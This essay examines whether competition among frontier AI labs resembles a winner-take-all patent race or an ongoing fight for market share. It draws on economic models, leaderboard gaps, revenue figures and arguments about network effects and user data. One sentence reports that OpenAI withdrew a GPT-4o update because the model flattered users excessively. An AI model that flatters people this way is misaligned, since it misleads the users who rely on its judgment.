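# Is Frontier AI a Race for One Prize or a Fight for Market Share?

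## What is a race for one prize, and how does competition for market share differ?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, investors, staff and computing power. Politicians, journalists and many economists describe this competition as a race. The pure form of this idea is a prize race, in which the first to reach a goal gets all or nearly all of the reward and the contest ends. The competition can also be described as a fight for market share, in which each firm's income depends on its share of a market that continues from year to year. A firm with a better model gains customers, but its rivals keep selling to the rest.

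If second place is worth nothing, a firm that holds back a model for three more months of testing may lose everything, so it has a strong motive to skip the testing. In a continuing market, the firm loses some sales from the same delay, but it still has a business that an accident could destroy.

### What frontier labs sell

A frontier lab is a firm whose best models are among the most capable available. As of December 2026, the leading ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) adds SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI and its chatbot Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax compete from some way behind the American firms.

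The labs' products all run on a foundation model, a large AI model that a firm trains once at high cost and then uses for many tasks. Labs sell access to it in several ways, the most familiar being the chatbot subscription. An individual pays $20 a month for the basic paid version of Claude and $100 to $200 for the version for heavier use, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Many people use chatbots without paying. This free use serves to attract customers, and Anthropic books its computing cost as sales and marketing.

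Larger sums can come through the API, the interface through which software calls a model. For example, an insurer might write software that sends each incoming letter to a model for sorting. The insurer pays by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, so its bill rises and falls with use.

Agents push that bill up. An agent is a program that runs a model repeatedly to finish a job with many steps, such as writing, testing and fixing a piece of software, and each step consumes tokens. In the third quarter of 2026, people on their employer's Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top five percent of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about twenty times as much.

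That comparison comes from *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn of the IPO prospectus that Anthropic filed in October. The prospectus also reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $13.06 billion from customers who pay by use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, some of them held by businesses.

Advertising, which pays for most search engines, is another possible source of revenue, but Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no plan to sell ads. Rijo also reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers, and that about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through such channels. This arrangement doesn't fit easily with the idea of a race, since Google is selling a rival's models alongside its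 own.

### The patent race

Economists worked out the theory of prize races in the late 1970s and the 1980s, with patents in mind. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models identical firms all trying to make the same invention. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend on research. Spending more raises its chance of success in any given week, but the date of success remains uncertain. The first firm to succeed receives a reward worth V.

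The mathematics is short. Call one firm's research effort x, the combined effort of all the firms X, the cost of the firm's effort c(x), and the rate at which it discounts future money r. Its expected profit is then

xV / (r + X) − c(x)

and its chance of being first is simply x / X. A firm that supplies 60 percent of the industry's research effort wins 60 percent of the time. As more firms enter, each spends less, because its own chance has shrunk, but their combined effort grows and the invention arrives sooner. Loury also found that the firms together spend more than would be best for them jointly, since no firm counts the damage that its own effort does to the others' chances.

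In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Each firm works faster when it has more rivals, which looks like the opposite of Loury's result. Vickers (1985), in his doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, thought the contrast somewhat misleading, because Loury's model measures a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's measures a rate of spending. A firm can spend faster and still spend less in total if the contest ends sooner.

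Vickers's deeper objection was that "properly speaking, they are not models of races". In both models, a firm's chance of success at any moment depends only on its effort at that moment, much like a lottery in which firms keep buying tickets. Past research gives a firm no advantage, so no firm is ever ahead.

A race has real leaders and followers only if progress accumulates. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) had two players move toward a finishing line for a prize they cannot divide, and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if the other player did not exist. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added luck to the research. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is only slightly behind drops out if it cannot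 jump ahead before the end.

These models differ a good deal in their results, but they share four assumptions:

1. There is one prize, and its value does not depend on how the contest goes.
2. There is a finish line. Everyone can tell when a firm has crossed it, and the contest stops there.
3. The first to arrive takes everything. Only the order counts, so a lead of one day earns as much as a lead of ten years.
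4. The losers get nothing. A firm that comes second cannot sell a slightly worse version of the invention to the customers who are left.

This is a tolerable simplification for patents, because the law determines who wins and excludes the second inventor. Even there, economists knew they were simplifying. In Jennifer Reinganum's models of the early 1980s, rivals could imitate the winner and the losers received some payoff.

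Writers on AI adopted this kind of model, most influentially Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in a 2016 model of teams that give up safety for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is a recent example that builds explicitly on the patent-race papers. Its labs start with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of a commercial prize, which Gan models with a contest success function, a formula that turns rivals' efforts or positions into chances of winning or shares of a reward. This softens the third assumption, because a lab that arrives slightly late still has a decent chance. To isolate the incentive to go faster, Gan deliberately leaves out whatever the labs earn from customers along the way, which is the income on which a market-share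 account rests.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI development is not a race for one prize. Their main target is the supposed race between the United States and China, but much of the argument applies to firms. They write that AI has no moment like the landing on the Moon, after which everyone agrees that the race is over. A winner also can't easily shut others out. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model of the same type four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow one route to a lasting lead, an AI good enough to improve itself, but they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough.

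### Income that keeps arriving

In a prize race between two firms, A and B, a single reward of 100 goes to whichever finishes first. If A has done 60 percent of the research, it has a 60 percent chance of getting 100 and a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. In a market, if A has the better product, it might take 60 this year while B takes 40, and customers spend another 100 next year.

Over a single year, the difference is smaller than it looks, because a firm that cares only about its average income is indifferent between a 60 percent chance of 100 and a certain 60. The two cases differ in what happens afterward. If the market stays split 60 to 40 for five years, A collects 300 and B collects 200, and B can still try to build something better. In the race, the loser gets nothing and has nothing left to compete for.

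A race for one prize differs from competition for market share in whether the division of profits stays open. A patent settles that division on the day of the invention, whereas customers who pay by the month or by the token can reconsider their choice. The prize in a race need not be a lump sum. In Loury's model it can be a stream of profits, and Vickers describes it that way.

Vickers notes that the economist Partha Dasgupta had already drawn this distinction, separating "tournament" research, which has winners and losers, from "non-tournament" research, in which a firm's costs fall smoothly as it does more research and nobody wins or loses outright. The AI literature now includes the second kind too. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms earns a continuing profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm that stops developing keeps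 earning from what it has already built, which a firm in a patent race cannot do.

Recent revenue figures look more like competition for market share than like a patent race. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue in 2026 at about $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, though the two firms have counted revenue differently. OpenAI nearly tripled its revenue in a year despite being in second place. But Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company is still far from profitable, so having customers does not guarantee that it will survive.

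A market can also be very unequal without being a prize race. In a winner-take-most market, the leader earns far more than its rivals, but some rivals survive, as when three firms split the 100 into 80, 15 and 5 and all stay in business. This differs from a prize race because the firm with 15 still has customers and a base from which to catch up, but many arguments about AI treat the two as the same.

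### Decisiveness and persistence

How close a market comes to a prize race depends largely on two quantities. Decisiveness is how strongly a lead in quality or timing raises a firm's share or its chance of winning. Economists often write it as an exponent, following Gordon Tullock. If A's product has quality a and B's has quality b, then A's share is

a^d / (a^d + b^d)

where d is the decisiveness. Let A's product be one and a half times as good as B's, however one measures that. With d equal to 1, the split is 60 to 40. With d equal to 2 it is 69 to 31, with 5 it is 88 to 12, and with 10 it is 98 to 2. The products have not changed at all from one case to the next. Only the customers' readiness to flock to the better one has.

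Persistence is how long a firm keeps the market share it gained from a lead after that lead ends. Suppose A and B compete in a market with revenue of 100 a year. A is ahead for one year and takes 60, and then B catches up, so that an even split would be natural again. If customers choose afresh every year, A falls back to 50 at once, and its lead earned it an extra 10. If half of A's advantage survives each year, A gets 60, then 55, then 52.5 and so on, and the extra adds up to 20. If nine tenths survives, the extra adds up to 100, which is a year's revenue for the entire market.

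A lasting market share is different from a lasting technical lead. Arbel and Tokson observe that labs swap places on the leaderboards every month, and in June Axios warned that Anthropic's position "could be fleeting". Both remarks are about how soon rivals catch up. A firm that loses its technical lead in a month can still keep its customers for years if switching is hard enough. It can also lose customers to a cheaper rival while it still has the lead.

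If leads are decisive but market shares do not persist, one firm takes nearly everything for a while and then another does, as in a series of small prize races. If shares persist but leads are not decisive, the market changes little. Vickers studied a related case, a series of patent races in which each result affects the next. He found that fierce competition in selling the product can make one firm steadily more dominant, while milder competition can let firms overtake one another in turn.

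When d and the fraction of an advantage that survives each year are both very high, the market effectively becomes a race for one prize. If d is 10 and nine tenths of any advantage survives each year, a single year in the lead earns A about 480 in extra income, compared with 10 when d is 1 and no advantage persists. B gets only 2 of the first year's 100. If that is too little to train its next model, B leaves the market, and A has in effect won the prize by pulling ahead that year.

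## Do AI firms compete for the whole market or share it?

Firms can compete for a whole market without a patent or a finish line. In 1859 the English reformer Edwin Chadwick distinguished competition "for the field" from competition "within the field of service". He was thinking of services such as water and gas, where rival companies laid pipes down the same streets. He wanted them to bid for the right to serve a whole district instead.

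Economists distinguish competition for the market, where firms compete to become the only supplier, often for a limited time, from competition in the market, where rival firms serve customers at the same time. The distinction appears in the title of Geroski's *Competition in Markets and Competition for Markets* (2003).

Harold Demsetz revived Chadwick's idea in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). Suppose one factory can make all of a state's license plates more cheaply than two could. The state will end up with one supplier, but if many firms can bid for the contract and the state picks the lowest price, the winner can't charge much more than its costs. Firms that sell side by side may also be competing for the whole market, each losing money today in the hope of becoming the only seller later.

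In the early 2000s David Evans and Richard Schmalensee applied this thinking to software and other industries that depend on research. Firms there compete mainly by trying to develop a product good enough to take over the market, and less on the price of existing products. The winner has a great deal of power until a rival develops the next such product. In spreadsheets, VisiCalc led first, then Lotus 1-2-3, then Microsoft's Excel. Excel has led ever since, so a series of temporary winners can end in a lasting one.

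Geroski (2004), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Competition Policy and Innovation*, explained why established leaders are prone to losing their place. Suppose a new kind of product would earn 100 but wipe out an old product that earns the leader 70. The leader would gain only 30 by introducing it, while an outsider would gain the full 100. Google may be an example. Arbel and Tokson recount that its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Google's profitable search business, which it had to protect, may be part of the reason.

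### Three patterns and how to tell them apart

Competition for the whole market can produce one lasting winner or a series of temporary ones, depending on how easily an outsider can displace the leader. If firms share the market instead, several suppliers operate at the same time. A few years of data should be enough to tell which is happening.

| Pattern | How long a lead lasts | How often the leader changes | Do rivals sell at the same time? |
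|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting winner | Many years | Almost never | Only at the margins |
| A series of temporary winners | A few years, until a better kind of product arrives | About once per generation of product | Mostly during the changeover |
| Several suppliers side by side | Weeks or months | Often, or nobody clearly leads | Yes, all the time |

A market can have a series of temporary winners and still be shared by several firms. Facebook quickly displaced MySpace, yet TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all operate alongside Facebook. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use both examples to argue that even a product that becomes more valuable as more people join doesn't always end up with a single supplier, or keep the same one.

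### Who has led on model quality, and for how long

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and was clearly ahead for the rest of that year. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found that by November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. Several of those models were free to download. The paper's first draft, written fourteen months earlier, described a market with one leader.

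Their ranking came from LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people put a request to two models and choose the better answer, and the models earn ratings like those of chess players. OpenAI's best model had 1340 points, Google DeepMind's 1303, xAI's 1290 and Anthropic's 1286. If two models are Δ points apart, the stronger one wins a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

so OpenAI's model would beat Google's about 55 percent of the time and Anthropic's about 58 percent. Against the original GPT-4, at 1186 points, it would win about 71 percent of the time. These figures may make the labs look closer than they were, because people comparing answers to everyday requests can miss differences that matter on harder work.

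OpenAI also lost first place in the rankings, briefly to Anthropic in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, and then to Google in early August. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI tended to release an update soon after losing the top spot. Customers switched more slowly than the rankings changed, and OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue.

The research group Epoch AI instead measures quality by combining scores on many tests into one index. OpenAI's first reasoning models set the record in September 2024, and OpenAI raised it in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. Google's lead was small, at 144.6 against 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, and the margins of error overlapped.

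Anthropic has led more recently. Its top model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to a Stanford University report summarized by Business Today (2026). In June, its Claude Fable 5 led an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have therefore each come first on at least one of these measures. OpenAI's first lead lasted about a year, and its first lead with reasoning models lasted about six months.

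The leading labs have usually been months apart. OpenAI has ranged from a month and a half ahead of the trend line in Epoch's index to almost six months behind it, and xAI has at times been more than eleven months behind. In May 2024, Google went from seven months behind the line to slightly ahead of it.

Jumps like Google's make any gap in months hard to measure, since labs release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the gap. Matching the trailing model with the next better model among the leaders makes the gap look too short, while matching it with the next worse one makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group and compare the lines.

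The choice affects estimates for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI put the best of them three months behind the best closed models in October 2025 and four months behind for January to May 2026. But the average gap in score from January to May was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress if the leading models gain 14 points a year, as Epoch found for the period since September 2024.

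A single comparison has the same problem. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching the score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, though, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

The lag also depends on the skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. A month earlier, Epoch had found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

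Researchers disagree about how close Chinese labs have come. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The Stanford researchers concluded that American and Chinese models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". Epoch AI reports the gap in months, while the Stanford researchers report a 2.7 percent difference in score, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. On either account, the leader has rivals less than a year behind.

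By the three tests, several suppliers have seemed to share the technical frontier since about the middle of 2024. Leads are short, first place changes hands, and the leading labs all sell at once. The market came closest to having a temporary winner in the year after GPT-4's release.

### Competition without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson think this situation will last. Their economic argument begins with how easily knowledge about AI spreads. Researchers publish papers and change employers, and rivals learn from a successful release that an approach works, as DeepSeek did from o1. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model from Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

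Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A lab that builds a better model therefore also helps its rivals improve theirs. Arbel and Tokson contrast this with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

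Many users treat models as interchangeable and switch when another is cheaper or more convenient. Those who care which model they use don't all want the most capable one, since speed, style, price and reliability matter too. Different labs can be best at different things, so there is no single ranking for one lab to top.

This is a good argument against a race that ends, but a weaker one against competition for the whole market, because a market can have a series of temporary winners. Lotus overtook VisiCalc in spreadsheets, for example, but did not win that market for good. The monthly reshuffling of leaderboards is better evidence against competition for the whole market, but only about model quality, since a firm can keep its market share after losing its technical lead.

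Arbel and Tokson's evidence that customers see models as interchangeable is also mixed. It includes "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", a memo leaked in May 2023 in which a Google engineer expected nimble open-source developers to beat the big labs. More than three years later, the closed models are still ahead and bring in billions of dollars a quarter. Many customers evidently pay for something that a free model a few months behind doesn't give them. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that there are strong arguments on both sides.

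### Few leaders, and the risk of tipping

Even if the spread of knowledge between firms prevents a single winner, the market may not be open. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj accept that secrecy and patents won't keep rivals out for long. But they point out that Google, Facebook and Amazon came to dominate even though competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine, Facebook and Amazon's store well.

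In their view, a leader protects its position by controlling what rivals need besides the idea. For AI, they list computing power, the capacity to run models for customers, safety procedures, the benchmarks used to judge models, large stocks of private data, and the data that users generate. They expect a few established firms to control these and newcomers to build applications on top, much as small developers build apps for other companies' phones.

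A market with three to five leading firms is concentrated by the usual measure. Competition authorities square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Five equal firms score 2,000 and three score 3,333. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American agencies consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Goldstein and Salib count three firms at the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or "three and a half" with xAI.

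They deny that this amounts to monopoly, because they define the market more broadly. Many firms trail the leaders with models that would have been the best in the world six months earlier and that cost far less to train. If customers accept those models, the leaders can't raise prices much. The answer depends on how many customers do accept them, and the leaders' revenue suggests that many prefer not to.

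Goldstein and Salib add that a little market power could even be useful, since the hope of profit leads firms to fund research. Geroski had similarly distinguished having a monopoly before an innovation from expecting one afterward. Only the expectation is needed as an incentive, and firms can still compete fiercely before the innovation.

Today's rivalry is hard to interpret because fierce competition can come before monopoly. Korinek and Vipra warn that AI may follow the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets also began with a first mover and then a rush of entrants, and firms competed fiercely for years and lost a great deal of money. When the losses became too large to bear, most firms left, and one or a few platforms began to earn monopoly profits. Each firm had entered hoping to tip the market, meaning that its small lead would grow until it had nearly all the customers,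 and in Demsetz's terms its early losses were its bid for that position.

Korinek and Vipra don't think the AI market is exactly like the market for social networks, because ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to each person as others join. But they see similar economies of scale, and they worry that a lab with better models could use those models to build the next ones faster.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally skeptical of antitrust action, is less worried about monopoly. Its paper *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* notes that several years into the boom, nobody has shown lasting market power or clear harm to competition. That fairly describes the market so far, but Korinek and Vipra's account would also lead us to expect several years without a monopoly, so this evidence does little to settle the question.

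Firms leaving the market would be a sign that it is tipping toward a single winner, and some did leave in 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own models, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these start-ups had realized how few competitors the market could support as training costs rose. None of the three was among the top four labs in Korinek and Vipra's November 2024 ranking, and all four of those labs still sell their own models two years later. However, many digital platforms competed for longer than that before their markets tipped.

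## Do network effects and user data push AI toward a single winner?

Korinek and Vipra's warning that AI could develop as the digital platforms did depends on some force turning a small lead into a large one. On the platforms, that force often came from users. A telephone is worth more when more people have one, which economists call a direct network effect. An indirect network effect works through other companies. Someone buying a personal computer in the early 1980s cared how many people owned the same kind, because software firms wrote more programs for the machines that sold well. Both examples come from Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985).

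In a data flywheel, users supply data, the firm uses it to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users.

### How a small lead takes the whole market

Suppose 100 people each use one of two messaging apps, A or B, and each user makes an app worth 10 cents a month more to everyone on it. A has 80 users and B has 20, so A's network is worth $8 a month to each user and B's is worth $2. To win over A's users, B's other features, such as speed or design, have to be worth over $6 a month more than A's. If they are worth only $4 more, B's users leave for A, and B ends up with nobody even though its features are better. If they are worth $7 more, A's users move to B, and each move gives the remaining users more reason to follow.

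The smaller product wins if its quality advantage exceeds the benefit per fellow user multiplied by the difference in user numbers. In this example, a $4 advantage is enough only if A starts with fewer than 70 users.

Luck can decide who gets the early lead. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* showed that chance events early in a market don't always average out and can settle the market shares for good. Suppose people choose an app once, one after another. Half prefer A by $2 a month, half prefer B by $2, and each earlier customer adds 10 cents a month to an app's value, as before. At first everyone follows their own taste. Eventually one app, say A, happens to get more than 20 customers ahead. A's network is then worth over $2 a month more than B's, so even people who prefer B choose A, and A gets every later customer. On average, this happens after about 440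 customers.

Strong preferences can keep a market from tipping to a single winner. If the market has only 100 people and half of them prefer B by $12 a month, A's network can never be worth enough to make them choose A.

Expectations matter as well. In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers choose before they know how large each network will be. A firm can charge

m + v(y) − z

where m is what the keenest customer would pay with no network at all, v(y) is the value of a network of the expected size y, and z is the total sales of all firms. A firm that customers expect to be large can charge more, so it sells more and does become large. With the same costs and the same tastes, some expectations leave one firm selling and others leave several.

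But if the products are compatible, so that users of one can reach the users of every other, y is the same for all firms and they end up with equal shares. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favor it.

### Group chats, app stores and connectors

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) concludes, like Korinek and Vipra, that growth in users has not so far made generative AI tools much more valuable to each user. Three of its four authors have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, and the fourth has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. Most people use a chatbot alone, and Goldstein and Salib point out that AI companies are not in the business of connecting users. In a social network, by contrast, doubling the membership roughly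 quadruples the number of possible connections.

OpenAI added group chats to ChatGPT in November 2025, which creates a network effect by giving people some reason to use what their friends use. But this kind of network effect is easy to escape. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) compares Zoom with Craigslist, the classified ads site. People on a Zoom call usually know each other and can agree to move. Craigslist's buyers and sellers are strangers with no way to organize a move, so they stay even though leaving is free. A group chat is more like Zoom because its members can also agree to switch.

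Network effects can also occur within a single company. Claude Tag, an AI agent that Anthropic launched in June 2026, works alongside a company's teams. It presumably becomes more useful as more colleagues give it work, but this gives other companies no reason to choose it.

An app store would be the obvious route to an indirect network effect. OpenAI opened one in January 2024, the GPT Store, where people could publish customized versions of ChatGPT. In a talk two days later, Hagiu thought that the strongest companies would combine learning from data with ordinary network effects, as Amazon and YouTube do, and that the store might put OpenAI among them. The store did not do that. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, calls it unsuccessful and describes the plugins for Claude as too thin to keep customers from leaving. This may be partly because these products are easy to move. An iPhone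 app won't run on an Android phone, but a customized chatbot is often little more than written instructions and a few files, which its maker can copy to a rival's service.

Connectors could have had a similar effect. A connector lets a chatbot use another program, for instance to read a calendar or search a company's files. If each lab had its own standard, software firms would write connectors for the most popular chatbot first. But Anthropic published an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. A software firm can now write one connector for all three. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the chatbots are compatible, at least for connectors. On their theory, OpenAI had the most reason to resist a shared standard because it had the most users. Its quick adoption suggests it didn't think it had a network of connectors worth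 protecting.

Open standards don't remove the risk altogether. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that they can also help a few companies build ecosystems and exclusive bundles. The brief lists network effects as a risk in applications, such as consumer and business services built on AI, and data feedback loops as a risk in the models themselves.

### How much protection data gives a leader

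Early writers on the AI market expected these loops to be strong. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, thought that models for the general public seemed to be competing for the market, since more users would mean better training. But they added that the ten-millionth user would improve a model less than the first, which affects how long a leader can stay ahead.

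Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, worked out how much. In their model, an established firm and a newcomer compete year after year. Customers value each firm's product at s + f(N), where s is its worth without any customer data and f(N) is what the firm has added by learning from N years of customers. Either firm can sell below cost to attract customers and their data. If both learn at the same rate, the newcomer wins when its s is higher than the established firm's by at least

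Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × (f(N₁ + j) − f(N₂ + j)), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, ...

Here N₁ and N₂ are the years of data the established firm and the newcomer already have, and δ is today's value of a dollar earned next year. Δ is a weighted average of the established firm's data advantage in this and every later year, assuming each firm would keep winning customers and learning from them.

Suppose data can add at most $10 a year to what a customer would pay. The established firm has five years of data, the newcomer has none, and the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9. If learning is slow, with each year of data adding $1 for up to ten years, the newcomer's product has to be worth $2.82 a year more than its rival's, apart from data, to win the customer. If learning is fast, with the first year of data adding $9 and the second adding the last $1, it has to be worth only $1.09 more. The newcomer starts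 further behind in the fast case, by $10 instead of $5, but it can catch up within two years and can afford to sell at a loss until then.

A newcomer with a better learning method can also win with less data, but it needs investors willing to cover its early losses. AI labs have mostly found such investors.

The basic model always produces a single winner because all its customers have the same tastes and buy whichever offer is better. The firm that wins one year wins every year after, since its data advantage only grows. Real AI customers want different things, so the model is much less useful for predicting whether the AI market will tip than for working out who would win a market that does.

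Learning can also be specific to one customer. Google Maps uses every driver's data to predict traffic for all of them, which is learning across users. A smart thermostat mostly learns one household's habits, and a chatbot's memory of a person's past conversations is similar. Hagiu and Wright found that the newcomer needs the same quality advantage in both cases, but the winner earns less when learning is specific to each customer. Customers can see they are tying themselves to the firm, so it has to offer them a lower price.

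Learning from a customer's own data makes that customer less likely to leave but does nothing to attract new ones. If a product also learns from its other users' data, it has a network effect, even if it is free and its users never interact. People who expect to be tied to a product want one that will keep improving, so they prefer the one they expect others to choose. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine benefits from this.

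A later article by Hagiu and Wright, *Is knowledge power?*, lists other limits on the advantage from user data. Rivals may be able to buy similar data, or copy the improvement without any data. Both limits apply to AI, because much of the text that labs train on is public and distillation works for a rival with few users of its own.

One of their points favors the leader, which is that data can stay valuable if rare cases matter. A system that warns drivers of collisions might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99 percent, but the last few percentage points are worth the most because lives depend on them. AI agents may be similar. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step job only 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time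 finishes it 90 percent of the time. If users' data help with the rare failures, the ten-millionth user of an agent could be worth more than the ten-millionth user of a chatbot.

### Do frontier models still learn from their users?

Goldstein and Salib think the flywheel has mostly stopped mattering. They write that until late 2024, labs improved their models mainly by pretraining them on more and more human-written text. Since OpenAI's first reasoning models, the most important method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems, a reliable way to check the answers, and virtual environments for the model to practice in. They conclude that user data are "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

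Goldstein and Salib also think that too much user data can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter people excessively. They take this as a sign that training on what users like can quickly make a model less useful.

The argument is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It is weaker for work such as advising a client or editing an essay, where the best evidence of success may be the customer's reaction. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might become important again as labs train models for a wider range of jobs. They imagine a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. But they doubt this person would count as a user, since the lab might have to pay them.

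Reinforcement learning may also have changed which customer data are useful. Narayanan and Kapur say the possible flywheel includes the environments in which a customer's agents run, step-by-step records of what those agents did, and the customer's private tests. For example, a bank's software and the record of an agent's attempts to fix it could make a good practice environment. Narayanan and Kapur call this flywheel "as-yet-unrealized" because companies have been reluctant to let labs train on such material, but they warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start it.

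The labs' behavior suggests they want at least some of these data. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of individual users who don't opt out. Business customers remained exempt.

In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci argue that although labs pretrain models largely on public text, people's prompts, corrections and preferences help with specialized tasks and unusual requests. They cite Portugal's competition authority, which reported in 2024 that models improve with exposure to a wider range of requests, especially rare ones that developers can't anticipate. Britain's competition authority noted in 2023 that firms with more users are better placed to collect and use feedback. Choi and colleagues add that good public training data may run short, which would make private data more valuable.

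Similarly, Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data are generated and who can use them, more than from the size of a firm's existing collection. On this view, newcomers gain little from the fact that anyone can download much of the public web, because they still can't see what a rival's customers do each day.

These writers describe how a flywheel could work but don't measure how strong its effect is. Choi and colleagues assume the early firm's advantage in their model. Goldstein and Salib argue against the flywheel based on how labs train models, but they don't estimate how much an extra million users would help a lab.

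The firm with the most users has not pulled far ahead in general ability, which is rough evidence that user data does not give a powerful advantage there. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index four months later. DeepSeek had few users when it followed OpenAI with a reasoning model. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models usually kept that position for only a few months.

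This test is less informative about particular skills. Programming is one of the strengths of Anthropic's Claude models, and many customers use them for it. Public rankings can't show whether those customers' data helped make Claude good at programming or whether they came because it was already good.

Using a lab's model can also make a customer more likely to stay with it, even if the lab learns nothing from that use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical market in which a company that builds on one lab's model gains experience that makes the same model cheaper to adapt next time. The lab can charge a low fee at first so that the company uses the model a lot and has more to lose by leaving. This advantage shrinks if the experience carries over to rival models, for instance if the company's instructions and tests work just as well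 with Gemini as with Claude.

### How strong a data advantage would have to be

The formula for decisiveness gives an idea of how much user data would have to improve a product to tip the market. Suppose A has 60 percent of the market and B has 40 percent, and their products differ only because of what each firm learned from its customers. A's share holds steady if its product is 1.5^(1/d) times as good as B's, where d is the decisiveness. A's extra customers therefore have to make its product 50 percent better than B's if d is 1, 22 percent better if d is 2, and only 4 percent better if d is 10. If the gain is smaller than this, A's lead shrinks, and if it is larger, the lead grows and the market tips.

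Even a weak feedback loop between user data and model quality could therefore tip a market where most customers choose the best product toward a single winner. Long agent jobs may be such a market, since a slightly more reliable model finishes many more of them. In everyday chat, many people are happy with any good model, so user data would have to improve a model much more to have the same effect.

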